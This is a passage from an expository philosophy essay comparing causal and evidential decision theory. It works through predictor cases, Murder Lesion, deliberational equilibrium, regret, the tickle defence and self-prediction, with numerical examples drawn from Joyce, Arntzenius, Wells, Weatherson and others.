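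The formula for causal utility takes your act credences as given, so it does not settle how to count options. A causalist who wants G to stay ahead can require that a duplicate take credence only from the option it duplicates. This requirement is reasonable, and it deals with Fortunate Prediction if your credences were even to begin with. It does not help with Utility Cycle, where no box duplicates another and the reversal does not depend on where C gets its credence. It also does not show that the credences Gallow uses are irrational, since they might come from evidence about how you actually choose.

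### Small credences and temporary reversals

It is risky to leave a new option out when you compare the old ones, even if you think you are unlikely to take it. An example in Schwarz's *Three kinds of preference* shows why. A highly reliable predictor has guessed which of three options you will take, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Prediction: A | Prediction: B | Prediction: C |
|---|---|---|---|
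| Choose A | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Choose B | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Choose C | 5 | 10 | 9 |

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the predictor is infallible. If only A and B are available, you can be sure she did not predict C. A then pays 1 more than B whichever prediction she made, so it has the higher causal utility. If C is also available and you have credence c that you will choose it, there is a probability c that she predicted C. If she did, B pays 10 more than A. By the earlier formula, B overtakes A once c exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or 1/11 (about 9%), which agrees with Schwarz's figure.

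The threshold is low because B gains much more if the predictor expects C than it loses otherwise. If B's payoff were 1,000 instead of 10 when the predictor expected C, a credence of just over 1 in 1,001 in that prediction would reverse the order. You can leave out an unlikely option only if the difference it would make is also small enough.

Schwarz adds that the reversal in his example may disappear as the agent deliberates. If she leans towards C, she expects the predictor to have foreseen this, in which case B yields 10 and C yields 9. As she becomes more confident that she will take B, she expects a prediction of B instead, in which case A yields 11 and B yields 10. Once she is sure of A, she expects 5 from A, 4 from B and 5 from C, so she has no reason to switch. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent would choose A even if she began with a higher causal utility for B. Her choice therefore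 reflects her causal ranking after her credences have changed, and does not directly reveal the ranking she started with. How her credences change depends on which options she thinks are available.

Schwarz's conclusion is fragile because A only ties with C at the end of deliberation. Suppose the predictor has a 1% chance of making each possible mistake. Someone sure of A would then value A at 5.01 and C at 5.09, so her deliberation could no longer stop at A. Even with an infallible predictor, she reaches A only if she keeps deliberating. If she has to act while her credence in C is still above 1/11, A has a lower causal utility than B.

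## What it costs to act on an outdated prediction of yourself

### Two ways to price the same choice

In Fortunate Prediction, a causalist who gives each of F and G a credence of one half takes G. Suppose the duplicate box F* then becomes available, and her evidence about how people choose now supports a credence of one third in each box. If she overlooks this and keeps using her old credences, she still takes G.

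The causal cost of her mistake is how far the causal utility of her act falls short of the best available, calculated with her up-to-date credences. With a credence of one third in each box, F has a causal utility of 30 and G has 24, so taking G has a causal cost of 6. The track-record cost is how far the average payoff of people who choose her act falls short of the best average for any available act. People who take G win $48 on average and people who take F win $40, so by track record her mistake gained her $8.

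Both measures are averages: a box's causal utility is what players would receive on average if everyone were given that box, while its track record is the average among those who pick it. Suppose there are 900 players, and 300 take each box. The predictor will have expected an F box from 80% of the 600 who take one and from 20% of the 300 who take G, for a total of 540 players. If the producers ignored everyone's choice and gave all 900 players box F, 540 would find $50 and the average would be $30, which is F's causal utility. If they gave everyone G, the other 360 would find $60 and the average would be $24, which is G's causal utility.

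A causalist cares about the crowd because she doesn't know which of its members she resembles, and her choice won't change what the producers have already put in her boxes. An evidentialist points out that nobody will override her choice. She will be someone who took G or someone who took F, and she would rather be someone who took G. Both sides accept all the figures, so more arithmetic can't settle their disagreement.

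The track record also depends on whose results you compare. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes Mary, an evidentialist who bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells Mary whether she will win. If she hears that she will win, she prefers winning $2 on the Red Sox to winning $1 on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 on the Red Sox to losing $2 on the Yankees. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of 70 cents.

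Arntzenius uses Mary to show that evidentialists, too, can foreseeably end up poorer. But among people who heard the same announcement, whether it was that they would win or that they would lose, those who bet on the Red Sox did better by $1. Mary can say that these are the comparisons that matter, because she has heard the announcement too. She can add that she is poor only because she hears bad announcements nine times out of ten, which is much like causalists' excuse for being poor in Newcomb's problem.

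Arntzenius also has to assume that the causalist who backs the Yankees has no credences about which bet he will place. If he were sure that he would back the Yankees, and then heard that he would lose, he would infer that the Red Sox would win. Backing the Red Sox would then have the higher causal utility, so he collects his 70 cents a game only because he does not predict his own bet.

Causal cost has a different weakness in that it changes as you make up your mind. Once the player in Fortunate Prediction is sure she will take G, she values G at 48 and F at 10. G, which had seemed 6 worse than F, now seems 38 better. In self-undermining decisions the change goes the other way, and an act looks attractive until you decide on it.

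### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan drew attention to such decisions in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, assigns numbers to one of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion. You have a gun aimed at King Alfred. If you shoot and hit him, his brother will take the throne and begin a golden age (worth 10). If you shoot and miss, Alfred will have you tortured (worth −10). If you refrain, nothing changes (worth 0). Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. People without the lesion never miss. The lesion also makes people more willing to shoot, so 70% of those with it shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Among people in your position, 30% have the lesion.

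Out of 1,000 such people, 300 have the lesion and 210 of these shoot. Of the 700 without it, 70 shoot. That makes 280 people who shoot, three quarters of whom miss. Among the 720 who refrain, 90 have the lesion, or one in eight. Your credence that you have the lesion is therefore 0.3 before you choose, 0.75 given that you shoot and 0.125 given that you refrain. So

U(shoot) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

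V(shoot) = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5

and refraining has a value of 0 on both theories. At the outset, then, refraining has a causal cost of 4 and shooting has a track-record cost of 5.

If s is your credence that you will shoot, P(lesion) is 0.125 + 0.625s and U(shoot) is 7.5 − 12.5s.

| | s = 0 | s = 0.28 | s = 0.6 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(lesion) | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| U(shoot) | 7.5 | 4 | 0 | −5 |
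| V(shoot) | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist who has taken More can say that she is $10 better off than if she had taken Less. But in Murder Lesion, the 280 people who shot and the 720 who refrained would all have been better off on average with the other act, by 5 and 7.5 respectively. Neither act is what philosophers call ratifiable, because neither still has the highest causal utility once you suppose that you have chosen it.

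Egan claimed that causal decision theory requires you to shoot, but that refraining is the only rational choice. He made the same claim about Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. *Egan and Agents* reports informal polls in which philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported Egan's verdict that Paul should not press. It explains this verdict by the principle that you should judge what an act will cause by the best evidence available, even when the act itself supplies that evidence. Causalists accuse evidentialists of behaving like ostriches, but in these cases the causalist ignores bad news about what her own act would cause.

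Philosophers disagree about how clear the cases are. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, calls them compelling. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about the button and can imagine a causalist pressing it on the grounds that pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases don't refute causal decision theory unless Newcomb's problem already does.

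A causalist who shares Egan's intuition might try to value each act by the credences she would have after choosing it. Shooting would then be worth −5, as Egan wants. But an act's causal utility, calculated with those credences, equals its evidential value, so the proposal turns her into an evidentialist. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, proves the same result for causal theories that use statements like "if I shot, I would hit". If you shoot, this statement is true exactly when you hit, so your credence in it given that you shoot equals your credence that you hit given that you shoot, which is 0.25. Fusco shows that the result also holds in a version of Lewis's theory in which the statement concerns only the chance of hitting. The proposal would also advise taking Less in Newcomb's problem, even though Egan agrees with causalists about that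 problem.

### When may you act on your evaluation?

Joyce rejects both of Egan's claims. Egan assumes that causalists must do whatever has the highest causal utility given their initial beliefs. According to Joyce, those beliefs only determine how you should evaluate your acts at that moment. He thinks causal decision theory has always implicitly set two conditions that must be met before you may act on that evaluation.

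One requirement on how you evaluate your acts, which Joyce calls Full Information, is that you take account of all your evidence about what they are likely to cause, including evidence about yourself. The other, Belief in Rationality, is that your evaluation must be consistent with being highly confident that you will do what maximises expected utility.

Your starting point in Murder Lesion fails both. If you regard yourself as rational, noticing that shooting has the higher causal utility gives you a reason to think you will shoot. Your credence of 0.28 that you will shoot does not yet reflect this, so you have not used all your evidence. You are also 72% confident that you will refrain, even though you evaluate refraining as the worse act. Your case for shooting depends on your low credence that you will shoot, because raising it would raise your credence that you have the lesion and so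 lower the causal utility of shooting.

Refraining doesn't avoid the problem, because the same argument applies in reverse when refraining is ahead. With fixed conditional credences, shooting has the higher causal utility only while s is below 0.6, and refraining has it only while s is above 0.6. Whichever act is ahead, then, you are less than 60% confident that you will perform it. Joyce does not say how much confidence is enough, so someone with s at 0.59 might insist that 59% is enough. But she still fails Full Information, because noticing that shooting is slightly ahead should make her a little more confident that she will shoot.

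### Deliberating in small steps

To find out where this process ends, Joyce uses a model of deliberation that Skyrms published in 1990. In each round you calculate the causal utility of every act from your current credences. You then average these utilities, weighted by your act credences, to get the utility of the status quo. You raise your credence in acts that are better than the status quo and lower your credence in acts that are worse. Finally, you use Jeffrey's rule to bring your credences about the states into line, and begin again. A simple rule for changing your act credences is

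new P(A) = old P(A) × U(A) / U(status quo).

The rule works only if all the utilities are positive, so we add 10 to every payoff in Murder Lesion, which does not affect how the acts compare. Shooting then starts with a utility of 14 and refraining with 10, and the status quo is worth 0.28 × 14 + 0.72 × 10 = 11.12. Your new credence that you will shoot is 0.28 × 14 / 11.12, or about 0.353, and your new credence that you have the lesion is 0.75 × 0.353 + 0.125 × 0.647, or about 0.345. On the original scale, the utility of shooting drops from 4 to 3.09. You start the second round with these figures.

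| Rounds completed | P(shoot) | P(lesion) | U(shoot), original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.280 | 0.300 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.345 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.385 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.467 | 0.417 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 0.533 | 0.458 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.589 | 0.493 | 0.14 |

The figures approach P(shoot) = 0.6 and P(lesion) = 0.5, where both acts have a utility of 0 and the rule no longer changes anything. If you instead start with a credence of 0.9 that you will shoot, it falls to 0.849 in the first round and continues towards the same 0.6. Adding more than 10 to the payoffs makes each step smaller but does not change where you stop. The one exception is if you start out certain of what you will do. The rule multiplies your old credence, so a credence of 0 stays at 0 however good the act looks.

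At this equilibrium you meet both of Joyce's conditions. Learning that the acts are tied gives you no reason to change your credences. You can also be certain that you will choose an act with the highest causal utility, but only because every act you might choose has it.

In Fortunate Prediction the model has two stable stopping points. F and G are tied when your total credence in the two F boxes is 19/33, about 58%. If you start with one third in each box, your credence in G falls to 0.286 in the first round and keeps falling towards 0. If you carry over a credence of one half in G from the smaller menu, it rises to 0.545 and keeps rising towards 1. A player who starts from this outdated prediction therefore ends up sure that she will choose G, and she meets Joyce's conditions.

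You could still object that she should have started with a credence of one third in G, because her evidence supported that. Full Information supports this objection, since it requires her to use such evidence. But that evidence was about players in general, and she now has better evidence about herself. The causal cost of 6 is real only for somebody who is still undecided. She has made her outdated prediction come true by acting on it, and she can expect to win $8 more than people who start with the right credences and reason their way to F.

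### Permission to shoot

Deliberation in Murder Lesion moves your credence in the lesion from 0.3 to 0.5, but your credence in the lesion given that you shoot stays at 0.75. So V(shoot) is still −5 at equilibrium, and three quarters of the people who shoot still miss. Joyce nevertheless concludes that you may rationally shoot or refrain. This answers the charge that causalists must shoot, but it doesn't support Egan's intuition that you must not shoot.

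Joyce tries to soften this by saying that a rational person will at least lean towards refraining. But he gets this result by updating in a different way, which holds fixed your credences in acts given states. If you instead hold fixed your credences in states given acts, you lean towards shooting, by 0.6 to 0.4. The button case fits Joyce's claim better, because there you lean towards refraining. Arntzenius gives the payoffs as −100 for pressing if you are a psychopath, 10 for pressing if you are not, and 0 for not pressing. The chance that you are a psychopath is 90% if you press and zero if you do not. Pressing and not pressing then tie when your credence that you will press is 10/99, or about 10%. (Arntzenius gives 10/110, at which pressing would still be slightly ahead.) Most people have the intuition that you should neither shoot nor press, so the lean at equilibrium is not a reliable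 guide to people's intuitions.

The equilibrium is also odd by a causalist's own standards. Suppose somebody offers to take the gun away, and your response to the offer is no evidence of whether you have the lesion. At equilibrium, your credence that you will shoot is 0.9 if you have the lesion and 0.3 if you don't. Keeping the gun is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = −3, so you should be willing to pay nearly 3 to lose it. Yet you could get the same result for free by not pulling the trigger, and you regard shooting as no worse than not shooting.

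Joyce might reply that you shouldn't use your act credences in this way. On his view, at equilibrium they measure how strongly you are motivated towards each act, and are no longer straightforward predictions. You believe that people with your motives shoot 60% of the time, but you need not believe that you have a 60% chance of shooting. If so, the figure of −3 may not apply to you. But the credence of 0.5 in the lesion is an average that uses 0.6 as the probability that you will shoot. If 0.6 is not your credence that you will shoot, Joyce needs some other reason for you to think that you are as likely as not to have the lesion.

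### Regret

Arntzenius thinks the standard causal rule goes wrong in these cases because it leads to foreseeable regret. His maxim is that if you are rational, you can never predict that you will come to regret what you decide. He supports it with a principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection. If all you are going to do is learn new evidence, you should find an option as desirable now as you expect to find it later. Your future self is like a friend who shares your values and initial credences but has since learned more than you. You should take such a friend's advice even if she can't tell you what she knows.

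Evidentialists violate the principle in Newcomb's problem, because they know that they will prefer More once they see what is in the boxes. Arntzenius shows that causalists satisfy it for anything they might learn before they act, as long as each state determines either the outcome of every act or the chances of its possible outcomes. You can check this in Murder Lesion, where shooting now has a causal utility of 4. You would value shooting at −5 if you learned that you will shoot and at 7.5 if you learned that you won't. Weighted by your current probabilities of shooting and not shooting, these average 0.28 × (−5) + 0.72 × 7.5 = 4.

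A causalist can satisfy this principle and still foresee regret. The average is 4 only because there is a 72% chance that she will not shoot. If she decides to shoot because of that average, she can be sure that she will soon value shooting at −5. She would regret refraining even more, since she would then value shooting at 7.5. Regret therefore can't justify Egan's verdict, because a causalist who wanted to regret her choice as little as possible would shoot. At equilibrium, the expected regrets are equal (0.6 × 5 = 0.4 × 7.5 = 3).

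Arntzenius's remedy is also to deliberate until your credences stop changing. He calls the result a mixed decision, but he doesn't mean that a chance device should choose for you. We rarely have such a device, and if we did, we would face a different decision with many more options. Joyce adds that a device wouldn't help. Suppose one will shoot for you with probability p. If using it tells you nothing about the lesion, its causal utility at the outset is 4p, which is less than the 4 you expect from shooting outright, so you would regret using the device too.

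For Arntzenius, a mixed decision is just having certain credences about your acts when you finish deliberating. Decision theory then evaluates those credences and doesn't determine which act is rational, a consequence he calls "odd, to say the least". This view lets you finish deliberating without foreseeing that further thought would change your mind. But you must still press the button or leave it alone. If you press, you will be 90% sure that you are a psychopath and will value pressing at −89, so the view removes regret from your deliberation but not from the act.

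Joyce accepts that you will regret your choice in Murder Lesion. He distinguishes a strong principle, that you may never choose an act you know you will regret choosing, from a weak one that applies only if you have an alternative you would not regret. In Murder Lesion you would regret either act, so the weak principle does not apply. The strong principle would forbid both acts, and Joyce takes this as a reason to reject it.

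He also argues that some regrets don't matter. If the lesion influences how people pick between tied acts, your pick is evidence of the lesion, and you will regret whichever act you pick. But if the lesion and the pick are merely correlated, perhaps through a common cause, Joyce says that you are not reasoning from an effect to its cause, so you are no better informed about what your act will cause. This is harder to accept, because the lesion determines whether you will hit Alfred, and your pick is good evidence of the lesion in either case. Full Information requires you to use any evidence that would change an act's causal utility, however the correlation arose.

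Joyce's permission to shoot can also lapse if there is a delay between deciding and acting. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan's case is not a counterexample, because Egan judges the theory by a different description of the decision from the one it uses. But he thinks the case raises a problem about intentions, because deciding means forming an intention, and a causalist can form one that immediately looks mistaken. Suppose you reach equilibrium, decide to shoot, and have a minute to wait before Alfred comes into range. You are now nearly certain that you will shoot, so U(shoot) is close to −5, and Full Information forbids you to act on the earlier tie. If you then decide to refrain, your credence in the lesion falls and shooting looks better again. You can therefore act on Joyce's permission only if you shoot before you update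 on your decision to shoot.

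## Where the independence of evidential advice ends

Murder Lesion seemed to give evidentialists less trouble than causalists, because V(shoot) stayed at −5 throughout deliberation. But V(shoot) was constant only because your conditional credences stayed fixed as you changed your mind.

### When credences given acts move

Joyce calls this way of changing your mind free updating, and contrasts it with constrained updating, which keeps your credences in acts given states fixed. A constrained updater still believes that people with the lesion shoot 70% of the time, that people without it shoot 10% of the time, and that she is no exception. If she becomes more confident that she will shoot, she must therefore become more confident that she has the lesion.

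Let l be her credence that she has the lesion. Then P(shoot) is 0.7l + 0.1(1 − l), or 0.1 + 0.6l. For P(shoot) to rise from 0.28 to 0.40, l has to rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Her credence in the lesion given that she shoots is then 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.875, and V(shoot) falls from −5 to −7.5.

This fall does not affect the advice, because refraining, which is worth 0, was already better. Other changes do affect it, such as the one in the table's last column, where hitting Alfred is worth 35 instead of 10.

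| P(shoot) | P(lesion) | P(lesion given shoot) | V(shoot), hit worth 10 | V(shoot), hit worth 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.4375 | 1.25 | 15.3125 |
| 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.75 | −5 | 1.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.875 | −7.5 | −4.375 |

In the variant, an evidentialist at first prefers to shoot. This makes her more confident that she will shoot, and once P(shoot) passes 0.30 she prefers to refrain. With Joyce's original payoffs, she at first prefers to refrain, but if this makes her confident enough that she will refrain, P(shoot) falls below 0.175 and she prefers to shoot, so she has the same kind of instability as the causalist.

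These figures show that evidential advice can depend on act credences. They are consistent with the weaker claim that it does not depend on them while conditional credences are fixed, so it matters which kind of updating is right. Joyce thinks free updating suits people who regard their choices as unrestricted by the lesion, and constrained updating suits people who regard their choices as partly caused by it. He prefers constrained updating in Murder Lesion, but says he has no principled argument against the alternative.

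Mathematically, constrained updating is Jeffrey's rule applied to the states instead of the acts. It would be the right response if a doctor told you that you had a 50% chance of having the lesion and you learned nothing else about how you would behave. It is unsurprising that this news would change V(shoot), but less clear that a change of plan should have the same effect. Constrained updating also keeps P(shoot) between 0.1 and 0.7, so it cannot describe someone who has decided to shoot and is nearly certain that she will.

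Some stories settle which kind of updating applies. Gallow's predictor is 90% accurate given either choice, so constrained updating would contradict the description of his game. The statistics in Murder Lesion, however, describe a population, and they don't determine which of them still apply to you after you have thought about what to do. Neither kind of updating fits if you decided to shoot only because of the arithmetic, and would have found it equally persuasive with or without the lesion. Your new confidence that you will shoot is then no evidence about the lesion, so your credence that you have it should stay at 0.3.

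### Noticing your own inclinations

According to the tickle defence, self-knowledge can also stop an act from being evidence. Once you notice your desire to smoke, your credence in cancer is 0.8 whichever act you choose. The evidential value of smoking is still −7, but that of abstaining falls from −2 to −8.

Learning about yourself has reversed the evidential advice. It has probably also made you more confident that you will smoke, but that did not cause the reversal. If you had promised a friend not to smoke, and so were only 10% confident that you would, the values would still be −7 and −8. And if you had become 90% confident that you would smoke without any change in your conditional credences, the values would have stayed at −7 and −2. The tickle defence therefore limits the independence claim without refuting it. Evidential advice can depend on evidence about your motives, even if it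 does not depend on how confident you are that you will act on them.

Eells developed the defence in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz identifies two assumptions behind it. One is that the gene makes people smoke by making them want to. Van Fraassen suggested a version of the case in which the gene also affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do so. Ahmed replies that in that case your real options are to try to smoke or not to try, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this reply.

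He is more worried about the other assumption, that you know what you want. Decision theory requires you to choose the best act given your actual beliefs and desires, which you could do reliably without being able to report any of them. Ahmed suggests that deliberation would inform you of your desire, because you would become confident that you were going to smoke. Schwarz objects that as long as you are only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news, and by the time you are certain, you have already made up your mind. This objection follows from the independence claim, because raising your credence that you will smoke does not by itself bring your credence in cancer given smoking closer to your credence in cancer given abstaining.

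Ahmed also has an argument that does not require you to feel the desire. Suppose you know that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if you abstain, it will be for that reason. Abstaining would then show only that you respond to bad news as evidentialists recommend. It would reveal nothing about the gene, so smoking would not be worse news after all.

Schwarz tries to construct a case that avoids this argument. In his Smoking Lesion 2, people with the gene want to smoke so badly that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You lack the gene and would rather do neither, but you do not know this. Since everyone with the gene smokes, abstaining would show that you lack it. That would be excellent news, so evidentialists must tell you to abstain. Ahmed's argument does not apply, because you cannot tell whether smoking is bad news for someone with your desires. Schwarz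 admits that he is not fully convinced the case is coherent.

Critics of the tickle defence have also used models of deliberation like the one Joyce takes from Skyrms. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger replies that a better understanding of rational deliberation leads to models in which the defence works, although he calls his proposal modest. If he is right, evidential values can change as you deliberate, because deliberation removes the correlation between your act and the state.

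### Menus that carry news

An evidentialist can also change her ranking of two options because a third is available, if its availability is evidence about what they are worth. The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to such cases. Suppose a new neighbour offers you beer or lemonade. Beer is worth 6 to you if she is relaxed about alcohol and 1 if she disapproves, and lemonade is worth 4 either way. If your credence that she is relaxed is 0.3, beer has an evidential value of 2.5, so you should choose lemonade. She then offers whiskey too. People who disapprove of alcohol rarely offer whiskey, so your credence that she is relaxed rises to 0.9. Beer now has an evidential value of 5.5, so you should choose beer over lemonade.

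You may hate whiskey and be certain that you will refuse it, so the switch to beer does not depend on your act credences. A causalist would switch too. The offer of whiskey might also affect what your neighbour infers about you, since asking for beer can suggest that you like drink when the alternative is lemonade, but that you are moderate when the alternative is whiskey. That would change the payoff of choosing beer, even if you already knew her attitude to alcohol. The independence claim assumes that a new option changes neither the payoffs of the old ones nor your credences in states given those acts, so it does not cover examples like this one.

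The same assumption does a lot of work in Utility Cycle. Gallow stipulates that when box C is closed, there is still a 10% chance that the predictor expected you to take it. Suppose instead that she knew C would be closed and never made that prediction. Her other predictions keep their relative chances, so given that you take A, there is an 8/9 chance that she expected A and a 1/9 chance that she expected B. Then

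V(A) = (8/9) × 0 + (1/9) × (−100) = −11.1

V(B) = (1/9) × 100 + (8/9) × 0 = 11.1.

An evidentialist must now take B when C is closed, although she is indifferent among all three boxes when C is open. By the same reasoning, she prefers C to B when A is closed, and A to C when B is closed, so her two-box rankings are cyclic, just as a causalist's are. She can explain this by the fact that the predictor fills the boxes differently when one of them is closed. Gallow's stipulation rules out this explanation, but it also removes the cycle, so his version is a problem only for causalists.

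### Predicting a later choice

So far, an evidentialist has not needed to predict what she will do. She does need to when one choice leads to another. In the story of Oliver, she gives up $60 to avoid hearing what is in the boxes, because she expects that if she listens she will take More. Let r be her credence that she would take Less even after listening. Then

V(listen) = 90r + 20(1 − r) = 20 + 70r.

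Refusing is worth 30, so she should listen if r is greater than 1/7. The advice about whether to listen therefore depends on a prediction of her own behaviour.

This is consistent with the independence claim, which concerns only the acts now available to her. Her credence that she will listen still makes no difference to whether she should. She cannot yet take Less or More, so her calculation treats taking either one as something that may happen if she listens. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz argues that you directly control only your present act and should treat your future acts like those of another agent. On this view, an evidentialist predicts her later choice, as she might predict a colleague's, because she does not directly control it.

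Unlike someone predicting a colleague, the evidentialist can foresee that her own later choice will be rational by her standards and still want to prevent it. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells asks whether a student who ought to study for tomorrow's test, but does not want to, can make it the case that she ought not to study. He thinks such manoeuvres should be impossible, but shows that evidential decision theory makes them possible and sometimes advisable. Refusing to listen to Oliver is similar in one respect, because it keeps the evidentialist from getting evidence that would make More the rational choice by her own standards.

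### Paying for ignorance in a fair game

The story of Oliver comes from an argument in Wells, *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019). In the original million-dollar game, an evidentialist who thought the predictor was 90% reliable would pay up to $799,000 not to look inside the opaque box. Wells does not think this shows that she is irrational, because even after paying she is richer on average than a causalist. But he also does not think her wealth shows that she is rational, because the predictor gives people like her better opportunities.

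Wells therefore designed a game in which everyone has the same opportunities. A distributor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000 in a box. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Before you choose, a predictor forecasts whether you will buy and sets a light. She turns it on if the box holds the check and she expects you to take it for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and she expects you to buy it. In the other two cases, she tosses a coin to decide. You can look at the light for free, but choosing without looking costs $2,000.

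If the predictor is infallible, the evidential values in dollars, before any fee, are as follows.

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| You see that the light is on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| You see that the light is off | −3,667 | −4,000 |
| You have not looked | −2,000 | 1,000 |

If the light is on and you buy, the predictor must have expected you to buy, and she would then have turned the light off if the box held the invoice. So you can be sure the box holds the check. If you take the box for free, there is a one in three chance that it holds the invoice. Similar reasoning favours buying when the light is off. Wells finds that buying is still better by about $200 in both cases if the predictor is only 99% reliable.

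Buying is better in the first two rows but worse in the third, because the light is on for only a quarter of people who buy and for three quarters of those who do not. An evidentialist knows that she will buy if she looks, which is worth −$2,000. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. So she pays and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Both have the same chance of getting the check. Wells concludes that the evidentialist is poorer because her theory gives bad advice.

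An evidentialist would do as well as a causalist if she could bind herself in advance to look and then take the box for free. Wells considers the objection that she does worse because she cannot bind herself. He replies that causalists cannot bind themselves either and still do better, so this inability does not explain the difference.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidentialists have the same opportunities as causalists but end up poorer. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though evidentialists typically have better opportunities. He also claims that in another case causalists do worse despite equal opportunities.

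In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) takes Ahmed's complaint to be that the two players start with different evidence, since each knows that she will later choose according to her own theory. This difference affects whether they should pay. Suppose a player has credence r that, if she looks, she will take the box for free whatever the light shows, and otherwise expects to buy it. Looking is then worth −2,000 + 3,000r on both theories, because neither the fee nor the later choice is evidence about what is in the box. On both theories she should pay if r is below 1/3, so a causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before the second choice would pay too. The theories disagree only about whether to buy the box after seeing the light.

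At that point the evidentialist can appeal to a track record again. Among people who have seen that the light is on, buyers make $3,000 on average and the others make $2,667. The causalist will reply that each buyer gave away $3,000 for a box she could have had for free. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, so Wells's game gives an evidentialist no new reason, by her own standards, to change her second choice. It does make her theory look worse, because she can foresee a loss that she would avoid if she expected to choose differently later.

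Weatherson thinks Ahmed's complaint would also undermine the argument from riches in Newcomb's problem. The players there also have different credences, because someone who expects to take both boxes thinks the opaque box is probably empty, while someone who expects to take one thinks it is probably full. If such a difference makes a comparison of winnings unfair, evidentialists cannot cite their winnings as an argument against causalists.

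He adds a game to which the complaint does not apply. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and publicly chooses Up or Down. A demon who has reliably predicted her strategy, but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. After heads, Up pays 40 if the demon guesses heads and 400 if he guesses tails, while Down pays nothing, so everyone chooses Up. After tails, Up pays 40 if the demon guesses heads and 28 if he guesses tails, while Down pays 0 if he guesses heads and 44 if he guesses tails.

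After tails, an evidentialist chooses Down. She expects the demon to have predicted this and to guess correctly, which gives her 44. If she chose Up, she would expect him to have predicted Up after either result, and so to guess at random, which would give her an average of 34. Because she chooses differently after heads and tails, the demon can always work out how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow has a causal theory that does not use act credences. Players who follow it choose Up after both results, so the demon has to guess at random and they average 127.

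Weatherson does not conclude that evidentialists are irrational. If the prize of 400 were less than 60, evidentialists would earn more on average than followers of Gallow's theory. Yet neither theory's advice would change, because players can win that prize only after heads, when everyone chooses Up anyway.

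## Whether you can have credences about a choice you are making

The man in Damascus needs a credence about whether he will stay before he can work out which city has the higher causal utility. Some philosophers think he cannot have this credence while he is still choosing. Their view is usually known by Isaac Levi's phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction."

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that while you are choosing among some acts, you cannot be certain that you will or will not perform a particular one of them. The strong thesis is that you cannot assign those acts any probability. If you are deciding between red and white wine, for example, the strong thesis implies that you cannot even be 60% confident that you will have the red. Most defenders apply both theses only to the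 choice you are making now, so you can still have credences about what other people will do, or about what you will do next week.

Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, quotes his remark that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to suppose that people have probabilities for things under their control. Hájek disagrees because you are uncertain what you will do while you deliberate, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Suppose you are choosing between jobs at two universities, and one raises its salary offer by $10,000. It is natural to think you have become more likely to accept that offer, even though you are still deliberating.

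### Betting on your own acts

The best-known argument for the strong thesis relies on a standard way of measuring credences. If you would pay at most $90 for a ticket that pays $200 if it wins, your betting rate is 90/200, or 0.45. Defenders of the argument take this rate to be your credence that the ticket will win.

Spohn argued that you have no betting rate for your own acts. Suppose act A is worth 6 to you and act B is worth 10, and you are offered a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15. Taking the bet and doing A gives you 6 − 10 + 15 = 11, which is better than doing B, so you should take it. Now suppose the bet costs 4 and pays 6. Taking it and doing A would give you only 8, so you should refuse it and do B. In both bets the price is two thirds of the prize, so anyone with a betting rate for A would treat them alike. You treat them differently because you care only whether the net gain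 is large enough to make A the better act.

Levi (2007) restates a different argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Suppose A is now worth 10 to you and B is worth 6, and you can buy a ticket at price x that pays 5 if you do A. You then have four options.

| | Buy the ticket | Do not buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 15 − x | 10 |
| Do B | 6 − x | 6 |

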